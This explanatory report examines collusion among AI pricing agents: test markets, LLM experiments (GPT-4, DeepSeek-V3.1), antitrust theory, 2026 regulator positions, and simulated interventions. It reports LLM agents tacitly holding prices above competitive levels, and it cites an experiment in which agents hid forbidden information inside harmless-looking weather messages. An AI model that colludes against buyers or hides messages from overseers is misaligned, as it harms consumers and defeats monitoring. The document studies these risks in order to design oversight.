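# Intervening against collusion among AI agents: whether a regulator or governing agent should act, and by what means

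## Collusion between pricing agents and how it is measured

A pricing agent is an AI system that sets prices or quantities for a firm. Hotels and airlines have used pricing software for decades, and online marketplaces spread it to small sellers. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which over a third of the sellers had automated their prices by 2015. The simplest programs follow a rule that a person wrote, such as staying one cent below the cheapest rival. Others learn a strategy by trial and error. The newest use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The firm writes an instruction in ordinary words, and the model reads recent sales figures and returns a price. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski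 and Shorrer, 2024) reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

When competing firms all let pricing agents set their prices, prices can settle above the competitive level. Economists call these prices supracompetitive. Buyers who still buy pay more, and some who would have bought at the lower price go without. The fall in consumer surplus, the amount buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they paid, measures both losses. It is harder to tell whether the high prices amount to collusion, because the same price can come from an agreement, from rivals who watch each other, or from error.

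### A test market with two firms

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from a small simulated market that Calvano and colleagues designed. Two firms sell similar but not identical products, and each unit costs 1 to make. In every period both firms choose a price at the same moment, buyers respond, and the firms see the result before they choose again. Out of 100 potential buyers, the number who choose firm 1 is

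q1 = 100 × e^((2 − p1)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p1)/0.25) + e^((2 − p2)/0.25) + 1]

where p1 and p2 are the two prices. The 2 stands for the quality of each product and the final 1 for the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 governs how readily buyers switch: the smaller it is, the more buyers a firm gains from a slight price cut. Firm 1's profit is (p1 − 1) × q1.

Two prices serve as benchmarks. The competitive price, or Nash price (pN), is the price at which no firm gains by changing its price alone in a single round. The monopoly price (pM) is the price that would maximise the firms' joint profit. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) derives both from the same trade-off. A firm that raises its price earns more on each sale but loses some buyers, and its best price is the one at which the two effects cancel out. For a firm acting alone, this gives pN = 1 + 0.25/(1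 − s), where s is the fraction of buyers that each firm serves at that price. A single owner of both firms would lose less from a price rise, because a buyer who switches to the other product still pays the same owner, so the formula becomes pM = 1 + 0.25/(1 − 2s). The numerical solutions are about 1.473 for pN and 1.925 for pM.

The collusion index places an average price p on the scale between them:

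Δ = (p − pN) / (pM − pN)

Garra recorded an average price of 1.73 in seven runs with agents built on the language model DeepSeek-V3.1. The index for that price is (1.73 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473), or 0.257 / 0.452, which is about 0.57. The average price was therefore a little more than halfway from the competitive level of 1.473 to the monopoly level of 1.925. The index is negative when prices are below the competitive level and greater than 1 when they are above the monopoly level.

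The demand formula also shows what each price means for buyers and firms when both firms charge it:

| Price | Units sold per firm | Potential buyers who buy nothing | Profit per firm | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 47.1 | 5.7% | 22.29 | 0 |
| 1.73 | 42.7 | 14.5% | 31.20 | 0.57 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 36.5 | 27.0% | 33.75 | 1 |

At a price of 1.73, the firms already collect about 78 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, although the price has risen only 57 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. This difference matters when comparing studies, because Calvano and colleagues calculate their index from profits and others use prices. The price index can also be the higher of the two. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets with four sellers and found that agents built on OpenAI's small model GPT-5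 nano drifted above the monopoly price and captured none of the monopoly's extra profit, because too many buyers had left. A high price index therefore indicates harm to buyers but doesn't prove that the sellers gained.

### How the threat of retaliation holds prices up

Suppose both firms charge 1.925 and earn 33.75 each per period. By the demand formula, a firm that cuts its price to about 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.925 serves 62 buyers instead of 36 and earns about 41. The rival's profit falls to about 20, which is less than it would earn under open competition. If the firms set prices only once, each would be tempted to cut its price, and neither could count on the other to hold.

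When the firms set prices repeatedly, the rival can see the cut and lower its own price in the next period. If the rival then stays at the competitive price, the firm that made the cut has gained about 7 once and forgoes about 11 in every period that follows. A firm that expects this reaction, and gives future profit enough weight, leaves its price alone. Its rival reasons the same way, so both stay at 1.925 without communicating. Calvano and colleagues calculate that, in this market, the threat of a permanent return to the competitive price is enough to deter a cut if a firm values next period's profit at roughly 40 per cent or more of the same profit today.

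The mechanism depends on firms being able to see a price cut and respond before the firm that made it has gained much. It also leaves little evidence, because if the threat of a price war works, no price war takes place, and an outsider who looks only at past prices sees two firms charging a steady high price.

### Agreement, mutual watching and error

In explicit collusion, rivals use any form of communication to agree to limit competition. The usual example is a cartel that meets to fix prices, but software agents that can message each other can also make such agreements. In tacit collusion, rivals keep prices high by watching and reacting to one another, without an agreement. Antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements, as Calvano and colleagues point out, so tacit collusion sustained by retaliation can raise prices as much as a cartel would and still fall outside the usual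 prohibition.

Prices can also be high because the agents are poor at pricing. The agents that Calvano and colleagues studied use Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the future profit from each possible next price, given each pair of prices from the last period. With 15 possible prices, the table holds 3,375 estimates. The agent usually picks the price with the best estimate but sometimes tries one at random, less often as time passes. If the random trials fade before the agent has properly tested a price cut, a poor estimate stays in the table and the agent never tries the cut again. Prices then stay high without any threat of punishment. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning agents with enough random trials showed no collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) follows earlier work in calling collusion "genuine" when reward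 and punishment sustain it and "spurious" when the agents have merely failed to find a profitable undercut.

Calvano and colleagues set out to show that their agents were genuinely colluding. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, each lasting until neither agent's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. The agents earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn. They then forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. The other agent lowered its price in response, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the first agent's overall profit in more than 95 per cent of cases. Agents without memory, which cannot punish a price cut, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit.

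Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) cast doubt on this reading in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents in the same market and reproduced both the high prices, with a price index of 0.67, and the reaction to a forced price cut. But when they forced one agent to *raise* its price, the rival also lowered its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. They then matched each agent with a scripted opponent that holds a high price until it is undercut, then charges the competitive price permanently. An agent that took account of retaliation would not undercut this opponent, but 77 per cent did so within four periods. They also calculated that the best possible reply to each agent's partner would have raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average, or by 10.4 per cent in five pairs trained until their strategies were stable, as in the original experiment.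 The one-period cut that Calvano and colleagues tested is unprofitable, but the agents never try a better-planned deviation that would increase their profit.

In support of Calvano and colleagues, both agents responded to a small forced price cut by dropping their prices further than the cut itself before recovering, which looks more like punishment than like a system drifting back to rest. The audit weakens that argument, since a deep drop also follows a price rise, which no cartel would want to punish. Buyers pay an equally high price either way, but the dispute matters for the choice of remedy. Changing what agents gain from high prices can counter threats of punishment between them, whereas separating two agents may break a habit they formed in training. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from different training runs and switched learning off, the price index fell from 0.67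 to 0.13. Their results concern Q-learning with a table of estimates and leave open whether more advanced agents learn real retaliation.

### Language models in the same market

Q-learning agents need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, so a shop is unlikely to use them. Language models come already trained. Fish and colleagues tested whether these models would reach supracompetitive prices without being told to. They released the first version of their study in January 2024, and its main results come from GPT-4, which several generations of models have since replaced. They chose GPT-4 because it found the best price in all three trial runs as a monopolist, while the other four models they tried never found it.

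Each run of the main experiment put two GPT-4 agents in the test market for 300 periods. In every period, each agent received its instruction, the unit cost, some text to discourage extremely high prices, and a record of the last 100 periods with both firms' prices and its own sales and profit. It also received the "plans" and "insights" it had written in the previous period, because the model has no memory between calls. It was not given the demand formula or told that its competitor was a computer program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

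Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instruction, P1 and P2, with 21 runs for each. Both instructed the agent to treat maximising long-run profit as its top priority and to explore different strategies. P1 added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". P2 encouraged risky or aggressive options for gathering data and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither version mentioned cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

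Over the last 50 periods, both versions produced prices and profits above the competitive level. Under P2 the average price was 1.689, an index of about 0.48. P1 led to markedly higher prices, in some runs above the monopoly price, and to profits close to those of a monopoly. The difference was far too large to be due to chance. When the researchers asked 20 fresh P1 agents whether lower prices sell more, all answered correctly, so the difference did not arise because only P2 mentions this. A firm could write either instruction in good faith, and an inspector who read P1 would find nothing objectionable in it.

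To find out why the agents avoided price cuts, Fish and colleagues split the agents' plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and about 60 per cent of those came from P1 agents. This correlation is weak evidence, because a model's written reasoning may not drive its choices. The researchers therefore rewound the simulations to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about the need to avoid a price war, and let the agent set its price again. They did this 3,024 times, using three different sentences. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, which is about 0.09 on the collusion index. The increase was larger for P2 agents (0.058) than for P1 agents (0.020), as expected if P1 agents already tended to be cautious.

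The test has an acknowledged flaw. It also erased the agent's "insights", so the new sentence was not the only change. A companion test partly addresses this. With the same erasure but with sentences in favour of undercutting, prices fell by 0.038, so the content of the plan evidently mattered. The effect is modest, though, and accounts for only part of the gap between the competitive price and the prices the agents charged. Price records from the same runs provide similar evidence. Agents tended to follow a competitor's price down or up in the next period, and more strongly under P1, but even there a cut of 0.10 went with a response of only about 0.01. Given the audit of Q-learning agents, this pattern is best read as consistent with retaliation rather than as proof of it.

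The latest version of the study, from August 2026, adds several checks. Prices stayed above the competitive level when demand fluctuated at random and when one firm had the better product. Twelve runs used a version of P2 that gave early profit more weight than late profit. In theory, this should weaken the threat of retaliation, but the average price hardly changed (1.685). When one firm used P1 and the other P2, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the P2 agent priced lower and earned more than the P1 agent.

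In February 2026 Fish and colleagues also ran P1 on GPT-5.2, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released two months earlier. Across 21 runs the average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, or 0.70 and 0.55 on the index, so the high prices were not specific to GPT-4. Average profit was 27.19, only about 43 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, which suggests that some pairs priced above the monopoly level or failed to coordinate their prices. They did not report a P2 comparison for GPT-5.2. The best evidence that wording matters in other models comes from Garra, who repeated both conditions with DeepSeek-V3.1. P1 again gave higher prices than P2, and 76 per cent of P1 runs ended above the competitive price. The average under P2 was below the competitive price. How far prices rise therefore depends on the model and its instruction, and in mixed markets on which models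 compete with each other.

### Who can intervene, and with what

A governor is any third party with power over a market's rules, such as a competition authority, a court, or an online marketplace that decides which sellers may trade on it and what they can see. A governor can also be software. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an automated institution that polices agents in a simulated market.

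A governor's interventions differ in what they change. A governor can use a message to inform, warn or instruct agents, but the message leaves payoffs unchanged. In the test market, two firms pricing at 1.925 would still earn 33.75 each after receiving one. Messages might still work, because a few words in an instruction have been found to shift prices, but an agent may not connect a warning with its own conduct. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said it would not, although GPT-4 agents had already arrived at high prices without being asked to.

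A penalty takes profit or market access from a firm after suspect conduct. It can make high prices unprofitable, provided the agent responds to its profits. But the governor has to decide which conduct is suspect, and it cannot tell from high prices alone whether the cause was an agreement, a silent threat or a badly trained agent. It therefore risks a false positive, in which it penalizes a firm that was competing independently.

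A structural rule is a standing rule on who competes, what sellers can see, how often prices move or which software is allowed. It can remove the conditions for retaliation, for instance by hiding rivals' prices, and it requires no finding about what any particular firm or agent did. But it limits firms' autonomy, meaning their freedom to choose their prices, products, software and responses to rivals, whether or not they had been competing. Garra has tried one intervention of each kind in the test market: a warning in the prompt, a hidden deduction from profits and an additional seller.

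## Whether a third party may intervene when the agents never agreed

A competition authority can fine two firms whose managers met and fixed a price, but usually not two firms whose pricing agents arrived at the same price by watching each other. Lawyers and economists were arguing about whether this distinction makes sense long before firms used learning software to set prices, and their arguments bear on how far a governor may intervene.

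Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, argues that communication leads to collusion, which leads to supracompetitive prices. He defines collusion as firms using strategies that reward a rival for keeping its price high and punish it for cutting. Of these three steps, US law targets only communication. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts have come to read those words as "agreement", and to find one they almost always want evidence that the firms communicated. High prices are legal on their own, and so are the strategies that sustain them if the firms arrived at those strategies without communicating, which lawyers call conscious parallelism.

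### Turner's objection and Posner's reply

The best-known defence of this rule comes from a 1962 article by Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor. *Solving the Oligopoly Problem* (1996) still described his approach as influential. Turner considered a seller with only a few rivals, which keeps its price where it is because it knows they would match a cut and it would win few new buyers. In his view, this seller behaves like any sensible firm by choosing the most profitable price in its circumstances, which include its rivals.

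A court that condemned this conduct would have to tell the firm what to do instead. If it ordered the firm to ignore its rivals, managers could not obey, because they cannot forget what they know about the competition when they set prices. If it ordered a lower price, it would have to work out the right price and revise it whenever costs or demand changed, as a regulator does for a water company. Turner therefore wanted courts to leave such pricing alone and preferred to break up concentrated industries. Stephen Breyer, who later joined the US Supreme Court, reasoned similarly in a 1988 case that Harrington quotes. He accepted that such pricing is undesirable but thought it "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy" for it.

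Richard Posner replied to Turner in 1969 that prices stay high only because each seller repeatedly decides not to undercut the others, expecting them to hold back too. In his view, a firm that raises its price and waits for rivals to follow has in effect made an offer, which rivals accept by following. If tacit collusion is a kind of agreement, existing law covers it, and courts can punish it as they punish a cartel.

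Posner later became a judge but did not turn this idea into law. Hylton, a law professor at Boston University, contrasts the 1969 article with Posner's very different approach in a 2015 opinion about the price of text messages. In an earlier ruling in the same litigation, Posner wrote that the Sherman Act does not require sellers to compete and "just forbids their agreeing or conspiring not to compete". These opinions indicate that American courts had not adopted his proposal nearly half a century later, but they don't prove that he had changed his mind about the economics, because an appeals judge has to follow precedent.

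### Judging by harm instead of agreement

Kaplow (2011), in *Direct versus Communications-Based Prohibitions on Price Fixing*, takes up Posner's economic argument without relying on the word "agreement". Economists explain lasting high prices with the theory of repeated games, which applies equally to firms that met and firms that merely understood each other, because the threat of retaliation sustains high prices in both cases. Kaplow therefore wants the law to target every coordinated price rise that enforcers can detect and punish effectively, whatever means the firms used to coordinate.

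This gives him an answer to Turner. Nobody needs to order a firm to behave irrationally, because a heavy enough penalty changes which behaviour is rational. In the test market, each firm earns an extra 11.46 per period by charging the monopoly price instead of the competitive one. If an authority catches one period of collusion in four, a fine of more than about 46 for each period caught makes the monopoly price less profitable than the competitive one. The authority doesn't have to tell the firm what to charge, but it does have to estimate how far prices rose. Kaplow counts this as a major challenge, but the authority needs the same estimate to set the right fine for an ordinary cartel.

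Kaplow also argues that requiring proof of communication has a perverse effect, which he calls the paradox of proof. When demand is steady, two sellers who can see each other's prices can easily coordinate without communicating. High prices in such a market are therefore poor evidence that the firms talked, and a court that requires communication will tend to let them go. When ten sellers offer secret discounts, coordinating without communication is very difficult, so high prices suggest that they talked and the court is more likely to convict. On these assumptions, the usual rule is most lenient where the danger to buyers is greatest. It would be lenient in the test market, which has two sellers and fully visible prices, and in many online markets where software reads every rival's price.

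Kaplow acknowledges that detection is the weak point of his approach. Enforcers would have to distinguish coordinated prices from competitive ones using indicators such as sudden price wars, the firms' internal records of cost and demand, and how easily firms in the market could coordinate. He leaves open how often enforcers would judge correctly, because the empirical evidence is incomplete.

### What the high price costs, and to whom

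The test market makes it possible to put figures on the harm. When both firms charge p, consumer surplus is

CS = 25 × ln(1 + 2e^((2 − p)/0.25))

The formula adds up what all 100 potential buyers gain from having the two products on offer at that price. A rough check is possible without the logarithm, because each small price rise costs buyers the amount of the rise on every unit they still buy. As the price rises from 1.473 to 1.925, total sales fall from about 94 units to 73, averaging about 86. Multiplying 86 by the price rise of 0.452 gives a loss to buyers of about 39, close to the formula's 38.8.

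| Price charged by both firms | Consumer surplus | Joint profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (competitive) | 71.5 | 44.6 | 116.1 |
| 1.73 | 48.2 | 62.4 | 110.7 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 32.7 | 67.5 | 100.2 |

Of the 38.8 that buyers lose at the monopoly price, 22.9 goes to the firms as extra profit. Nobody receives the remaining 15.9, which is lost because about 21 buyers who would have bought at 1.473 now buy nothing, although the product was worth more to them than the 1 it costs to make.

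A consumer-only standard counts the buyers' whole loss of 38.8 as harm and gives the firms' gain no weight. A total-welfare standard treats 22.9 of that loss as a transfer from buyers to firms and counts only the remaining 15.9. The two standards diverge most when collusion is partial. At 1.73, the average price Garra recorded with DeepSeek agents, buyers lose 23.3 per period, or 60 per cent of their loss at the monopoly price. Total welfare falls by only 5.4, or 34 per cent of its loss at the monopoly price. Suppose inspecting and adapting the software costs the firms 10 per period and brings the price back to 1.473. This is clearly worthwhile on a consumer-only standard, but on a total-welfare standard it produces a net loss of 4.6 per period. If prices had reached the monopoly level of 1.925, the benefit would have exceeded the cost even on a total-welfare standard.

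People who judge by freedom ask instead whether anyone used force, committed fraud or broke a promise. Two firms that each set their own price have done none of these things, and a buyer who refuses to pay 1.925 keeps the money. On this view, the buyers' loss, however large, gives a governor no right to act, and a rule on pricing software restricts firms that have wronged nobody. But the same reasoning protects an ordinary cartel, since its members joined freely and its customers can also refuse to buy. Anyone who accepts the ban on cartels already accepts that harm to outsiders can justify limits on what firms do. Concern for freedom then affects how to intervene, favouring means that leave firms as many decisions as possible.

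### The cost of punishing competition

Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor at Chicago, argued in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984) that courts will sometimes tolerate harmful practices and sometimes condemn beneficial ones, and that the second mistake does more harm. If a court wrongly tolerates a high price, the profits attract new sellers, who bring the price down. If it condemns a practice that benefits buyers, its precedent deters every other firm from the practice, and no market force corrects the error.

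The danger is severe with prices because the suspect conduct looks much like ordinary competition. A seller that immediately matches a rival's price cut may be punishing the rival for undercutting a price they had both kept high, or it may be competing as buyers hope it will.

Suppose that in the test market a rule against retaliation lowers the colluding price from 1.73 to 1.473, which gains buyers 23.3 per period. Suppose also that in competitive markets of the same size, fear of a mistaken fine makes sellers slower to match each other's price cuts and leaves prices 0.05 higher, so buyers there lose 4.7 per period. The rule then helps buyers overall only if there are fewer than about five such competitive markets for every colluding one. Nobody knows the real ratio, and much of the disagreement between Kaplow and Easterbrook comes from their different guesses about it.

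New sellers may take years to arrive where land, licences or a large customer base are hard to obtain, so Easterbrook's confidence in them is open to doubt. His point about wrongful punishment does not depend on that confidence. Kaplow agrees that false positives should be central to the design of the rules, but he argues that a ban on communication handles them worse than a direct approach, because it tends to catch cases where there is less harm to prevent and a greater risk of deterring legitimate conduct. A post on Oxford Law Blogs raises the concern that AI pricing may alter the balance between false positives and false negatives.

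### When a governor can test the seller's strategy

Harrington explains that courts look for communication because they cannot observe what managers were thinking. If one petrol station raises its price and another follows, both may be reacting to a more expensive delivery, or the second may have accepted the first's invitation to collude. A pricing agent's strategy, by contrast, is "in principle, observable". A governor can read the agent's code, or feed it different sets of prices and record how it responds.

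Harrington therefore proposes to ban certain pricing algorithms without requiring proof that firms communicated. He illustrates this with a market in which two firms can charge only a high or a low price. An algorithm that always charges the low price poses no threat. Another algorithm charges the high price if both firms did so in the previous period, and the low price otherwise. It threatens any rival that cuts its price, and if both firms use it, the high price can last. In this market, the ban would cover every algorithm whose price depends on the rival's previous price. Harrington warns against applying that definition to real markets, where firms have good reasons to look at rivals' prices.

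He suggests a programme of simulations to find out which definition would work in practice. Researchers would let many learning algorithms compete under varied conditions and record which pairs end up with high prices. They would then look for properties that the high-priced pairs have and the competitive pairs lack. Finally, they would rerun the markets with those properties forbidden and check that high prices become rarer and competitive prices stay undistorted.

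Reading the code works for simple software such as Q-learning, where an inspector can look up in a table which price the agent prefers in each situation. With deep neural networks, the link between code and decision is too complex to follow, so the inspector has to run the agent and watch it. The same is true of language models, whose written instructions may reveal as little as the P1 prompt does. Testing is also limited, because nobody can try every combination of costs, demand and rival prices, and an agent that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did when it raised prices a year ago.

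Harrington judges a ban by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a test flags a collusive algorithm divided by the probability that it flags a competitive one. Suppose a test flags 80 per cent of collusive agents and 8 per cent of competitive ones, a ratio of 10. If 10 agents out of 100 are collusive, the test flags 8 of them and about 7 of the 90 others, so nearly half of the firms it exposes to a penalty are competing. If the test flagged only 1 per cent of competitive agents, that share would fall to about one in ten. Harrington does not advise maximising the ratio, though, because a test that strict would let many colluding firms escape.

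He is optimistic that good tests exist. He says the benefits of pricing software come from estimating demand, finding the best price for current conditions, reacting quickly when conditions change and tailoring prices to customers, whereas collusion requires influencing what rivals will charge in future. He calls this distinction a first cut, and the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso complicates it. Most Q-learning agents cut their prices whether a rival has lowered or raised its own, so testing only price cuts would indicate a threat of punishment where there may be none. A useful test has to include price rises and check whether a rival could profit from a well-planned deviation.

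Turner's first objection is much weaker for AI agents, because a programmer can remove rivals' prices from an agent's inputs and a governor can check that this was done, whereas a manager cannot forget what rivals charge. A related problem remains, because an agent that cannot see a rival's lower price cannot match it, and its customers pay more. The worry about price regulation also still applies if a governor condemns an agent merely because its price is high. It applies less to a ban on particular ways of responding to rivals, because the firm still sets its own price.

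Posner's economic argument for his proposal applies equally to software, since agents can sustain high prices whether or not anyone spoke, but the result is harder to call an agreement. In Harrington's central example, each manager buys a learning program without knowing what it will do or that the competitor has one too, so there is no meeting of minds between them. Harrington doubts that the programs can supply one. He cites the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment of a man who follows a rulebook to produce correct answers in Chinese without understanding the language. Harrington concludes that such firms do not violate the main US cartel provision, and the US Department of Justice said in 2017 that independent adoption of similar algorithms is unlikely to create liability. Harrington also reports the opposing view that programmers can always build in compliance with the law. He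 replies that compliance, as courts now define it, only means that the programs don't communicate. He sees a better legal basis in the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and does not mention agreement.

Kaplow's approach gains the most when it is applied to AI agents, because it needs no theory of what a machine understands and a governor that can rerun an agent has better evidence than a price chart. The firm is also a clear target for a fine, since it can change the model or the instruction even if it cannot explain the agent's choices. But Kaplow confines the approach to *coordinated* price rises. Agents that charge too much because they never learned to undercut have not coordinated, so a penalty for collusion would punish them for something they did not do. To protect buyers from such agents, a governor needs tools that do not depend on blame.

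### Two meanings of a firm's autonomy

Every penalty and structural rule reduces a firm's autonomy in the sense of freedom from interference. European law also has a second idea of autonomy, under which a firm loses autonomy by colluding.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between firms that restrict competition. In 1972 the EU Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination, short of an agreement, in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. In *Suiker Unie*, a 1975 judgment on sugar producers, it added that each firm must decide independently how to act on the market. This makes independence a duty as well as a right, and firms that coordinate with rivals have given it up. An authority that stops them makes them decide for themselves again.

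The same judgment limits the case for strong action against colluding agents, because it preserves the right of firms to "adapt themselves intelligently to the existing and anticipated conduct of their competitors". It rules out direct or indirect contact by which a firm influences a competitor's conduct or reveals its own plans, so two agents that exchange messages about next week's prices break the law. In 1993, in a case about wood pulp, the court held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if concertation is the only plausible explanation. An agent that reads public prices and responds to them therefore appears to stay within the law, even if it and its rival end up near the monopoly price.

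Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, treats this as a gap in Article 101, because self-learning systems may coordinate prices without human input or an explicit agreement. The gap can't be closed by arguing that a firm no longer decides independently once its agent's price depends on another agent's reactions. The same argument would apply to a shopkeeper who holds a price steady because the shop across the road would match a cut, and the court has expressly protected intelligent adaptation of that kind. The duty of independence gives a governor good grounds to act against contact between agents, but intervention against agents that only watch each other has to be justified by harm to buyers.

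### Coordination that a governor should leave alone

Some coordination between agents harms no one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents go wrong. Agents miscoordinate when they want the same outcome but fail to act together. They are in conflict when their goals differ and they fail to cooperate. They collude when they cooperate even though others have good reason to want them not to. Only collusion calls for less cooperation, and a rule that suppressed all coordination to prevent it would make miscoordination and conflict more likely.

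Two self-driving cars that follow different conventions about who gives way, for example, may crash even though both are trying to avoid it, so everyone benefits if their makers agree on one. Warehouse robots need to share their positions, and software agents that detect a fraudulent website may usefully warn one another. Price collusion differs from these cases because it harms people outside the arrangement. A common convention benefits both the cars' passengers and the people around them, whereas at the monopoly price the two sellers in the test market gain 22.9 per period and buyers, who had no part in the arrangement, lose 38.8.

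Technical standards can both help and harm competition. *AI agents*, a July 2026 press release from France's Autorité de la concurrence on its opinion about the sector, notes that common standards can help competition by fostering innovation, since they let agents work with many different services. It also warns that a few companies could gain control of the standards and impose their own conditions. A shared format might also make collusion easier if it let sellers instantly read their rivals' prices, because retaliation depends on seeing a price cut quickly. A governor could respond by allowing agents to exchange safety alerts, product descriptions and their own suppliers' stock levels, while barring messages about future prices.

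Such a filter is useful but easy to overestimate. In *AI and collusion* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cites an experiment in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather. The governor therefore also has to monitor prices.

### What the authorities said about agents in 2026

European authorities agree that a firm cannot escape liability by blaming its software. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare an algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under the firm's direction or control. The firm is liable even if algorithms informed its actions. Prompers, Ford and colleagues (2026) quote this passage in *Agentic AI*, a post for the law firm Linklaters, and apply it to AI agents. They expect enforcers to ask whether a company could reasonably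 have predicted or prevented its agent's conduct, and whether it supervised the agent properly.

The guidelines make a firm responsible for its agent's conduct but do not establish whether that conduct is unlawful. Prompers and colleagues note that purely parallel conduct remains legal and is hard to distinguish from illegal price signalling. A firm is therefore fully responsible if its agent joins a cartel, but it is not liable under Article 101 if the agent merely learned to keep prices high.

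In March 2026, the CMA, the UK's competition and consumer authority, accepted that advanced AI systems might learn to coordinate without any human intention to collude. The UK prohibition, like the EU one, requires an agreement or a concerted practice. But the CMA can also open a market investigation, in which it examines why competition works poorly in a whole market and imposes remedies. It doesn't have to show that the firms reached any understanding. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, it needs no evidence of wrongdoing, and it can even order a firm to sell part of its business.

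This power resembles what Turner wanted because it changes market conditions rather than ordering each firm to price as if it had no rivals. It also does not declare a firm a lawbreaker for what its software learned, so a mistake harms the firm less than a wrongful conviction would. The harm may still be substantial, since a firm that did nothing unlawful can lose a business unit or the use of its preferred software.

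The CMA also advised firms to test how an agent reacts to different wordings of its prompt and to add explicit instructions against collusion. Testing fits the evidence that a few innocent words can change prices. Explicit instructions are less certain to help, and Prompers and colleagues warn that an agent may treat antitrust law as a minor constraint on its main goal of making a profit. Firms that break the prohibition risk fines of up to 10 per cent of annual turnover.

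A few days later the CMA published a separate paper, *Agentic AI and consumers*, with guidance for businesses. The law firm HSF Kramer explains in *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) that UK consumer law treats an AI agent's conduct in the same way as a person's. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, reads the paper in *AI and Consumer Markets* as a sign that the CMA will scrutinise dealings between agents on competition grounds even where the people behind them agreed on nothing. Consumer law could apply to an agent that misleads a buyer about a price, but it offers much less protection when the price is too high yet accurate and clearly displayed.

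The French authority was more reserved. Its *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026) covers the whole market for AI agents and concentrates on the power of large providers. Companies it consulted raised the risk of algorithmic collusion, and it thought this could arise in online shopping if agents began to take part in price negotiations. At the time, no service in France allowed an agent to complete a purchase. None of the six recommendations deals specifically with collusion. The authority wants public bodies to apply existing law in full and, where an innovation requires more, to start with soft law such as guidelines. It would leave any new legislation to the European Union.

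This caution is reasonable, because a rule for a market that barely exists could easily restrict the wrong conduct. But guidelines can only explain the existing prohibition, not extend it to agents that never agreed, so the legal gap remains until a legislature acts or an authority uses a power like the CMA's.

### Four questions for judging an intervention

None of these scholars or authorities offers a single test that fits a warning, a fine and a market rule. The four questions below are this report's own proposal, based on the points that the arguments depended on. Their answers can conflict, since the mildest measure may help buyers least.

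1. Does the intervention address harm to buyers? There should be good evidence that prices are above the competitive level, or are likely to get there, and a reason to expect the measure to bring them down. In the test market, preventing a rise from 1.473 to 1.73 is worth 23.3 per period to buyers. A measure that costs them more than that in worse service or fewer products fails, however much collusion it prevents.

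2. Do firms know the rule in advance? A firm can test its agent only against a standard that it can read. A published list of forbidden responses to rivals, together with the test for them, meets this condition. A fine for prices that an authority later finds excessive does not.

3. Can a firm comply without ignoring its rivals? Buyers benefit when a seller notices a lower price and matches it. A rule should leave room for that response, or the governor should be able to show that what buyers gain from weaker retaliation exceeds what they lose from slower price cuts.

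4. Is there a milder means, and can the firm appeal? A governor should choose the measure that leaves firms the most freedom among those that work. A warning that agents disregard is not a milder means in this sense, because it does nothing for buyers. An appeal has to let someone other than the original decision-maker rerun the agent on the same data and lift the sanction if the finding was wrong. It also has to come quickly enough to matter, especially where software imposes the penalty and the firm could lose its customers before a person looks at the case.

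## Warnings, hidden penalties, vetoes and an added competitor in a simulated duopoly

Garra tested a message, a penalty and a structural rule on the same agents in the same market, so their effects can be compared fairly. The experiments used pairs of agents built on DeepSeek-V3.1 because GPT-4, the model behind the main results of Fish and colleagues, was too expensive. The whole set cost about $100. The agents set prices in the test market for 300 periods, following either the cautious instruction P1 or the more experimental P2. Each combination of instruction and intervention had seven runs, and the results are averages over the last 50 periods.

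The warning consists of two sentences in each agent's prompt, stating that an antitrust regulator monitors the market and that "sustained supra-competitive pricing patterns may trigger intervention or penalties". No penalty followed, whatever the agents charged, and the warning did not specify which prices count as supracompetitive.

The penalty is a deduction from profit. In every period, the simulated regulator works out each firm's overcharge, which is the amount by which its price exceeds the competitive price of 1.473, multiplied by the units it sold. The regulator keeps a running total, X, which fades over time:

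X = 0.9 × previous X + 0.15 × overcharge

It then sets a detection probability, φ. This is zero for the first 24 periods and afterwards depends on the collusion index of the average market price:

φ = 0.02 + 0.8 × (average index over the last 25 periods − 0.2) + 0.5 × (rise in the index since the last period)

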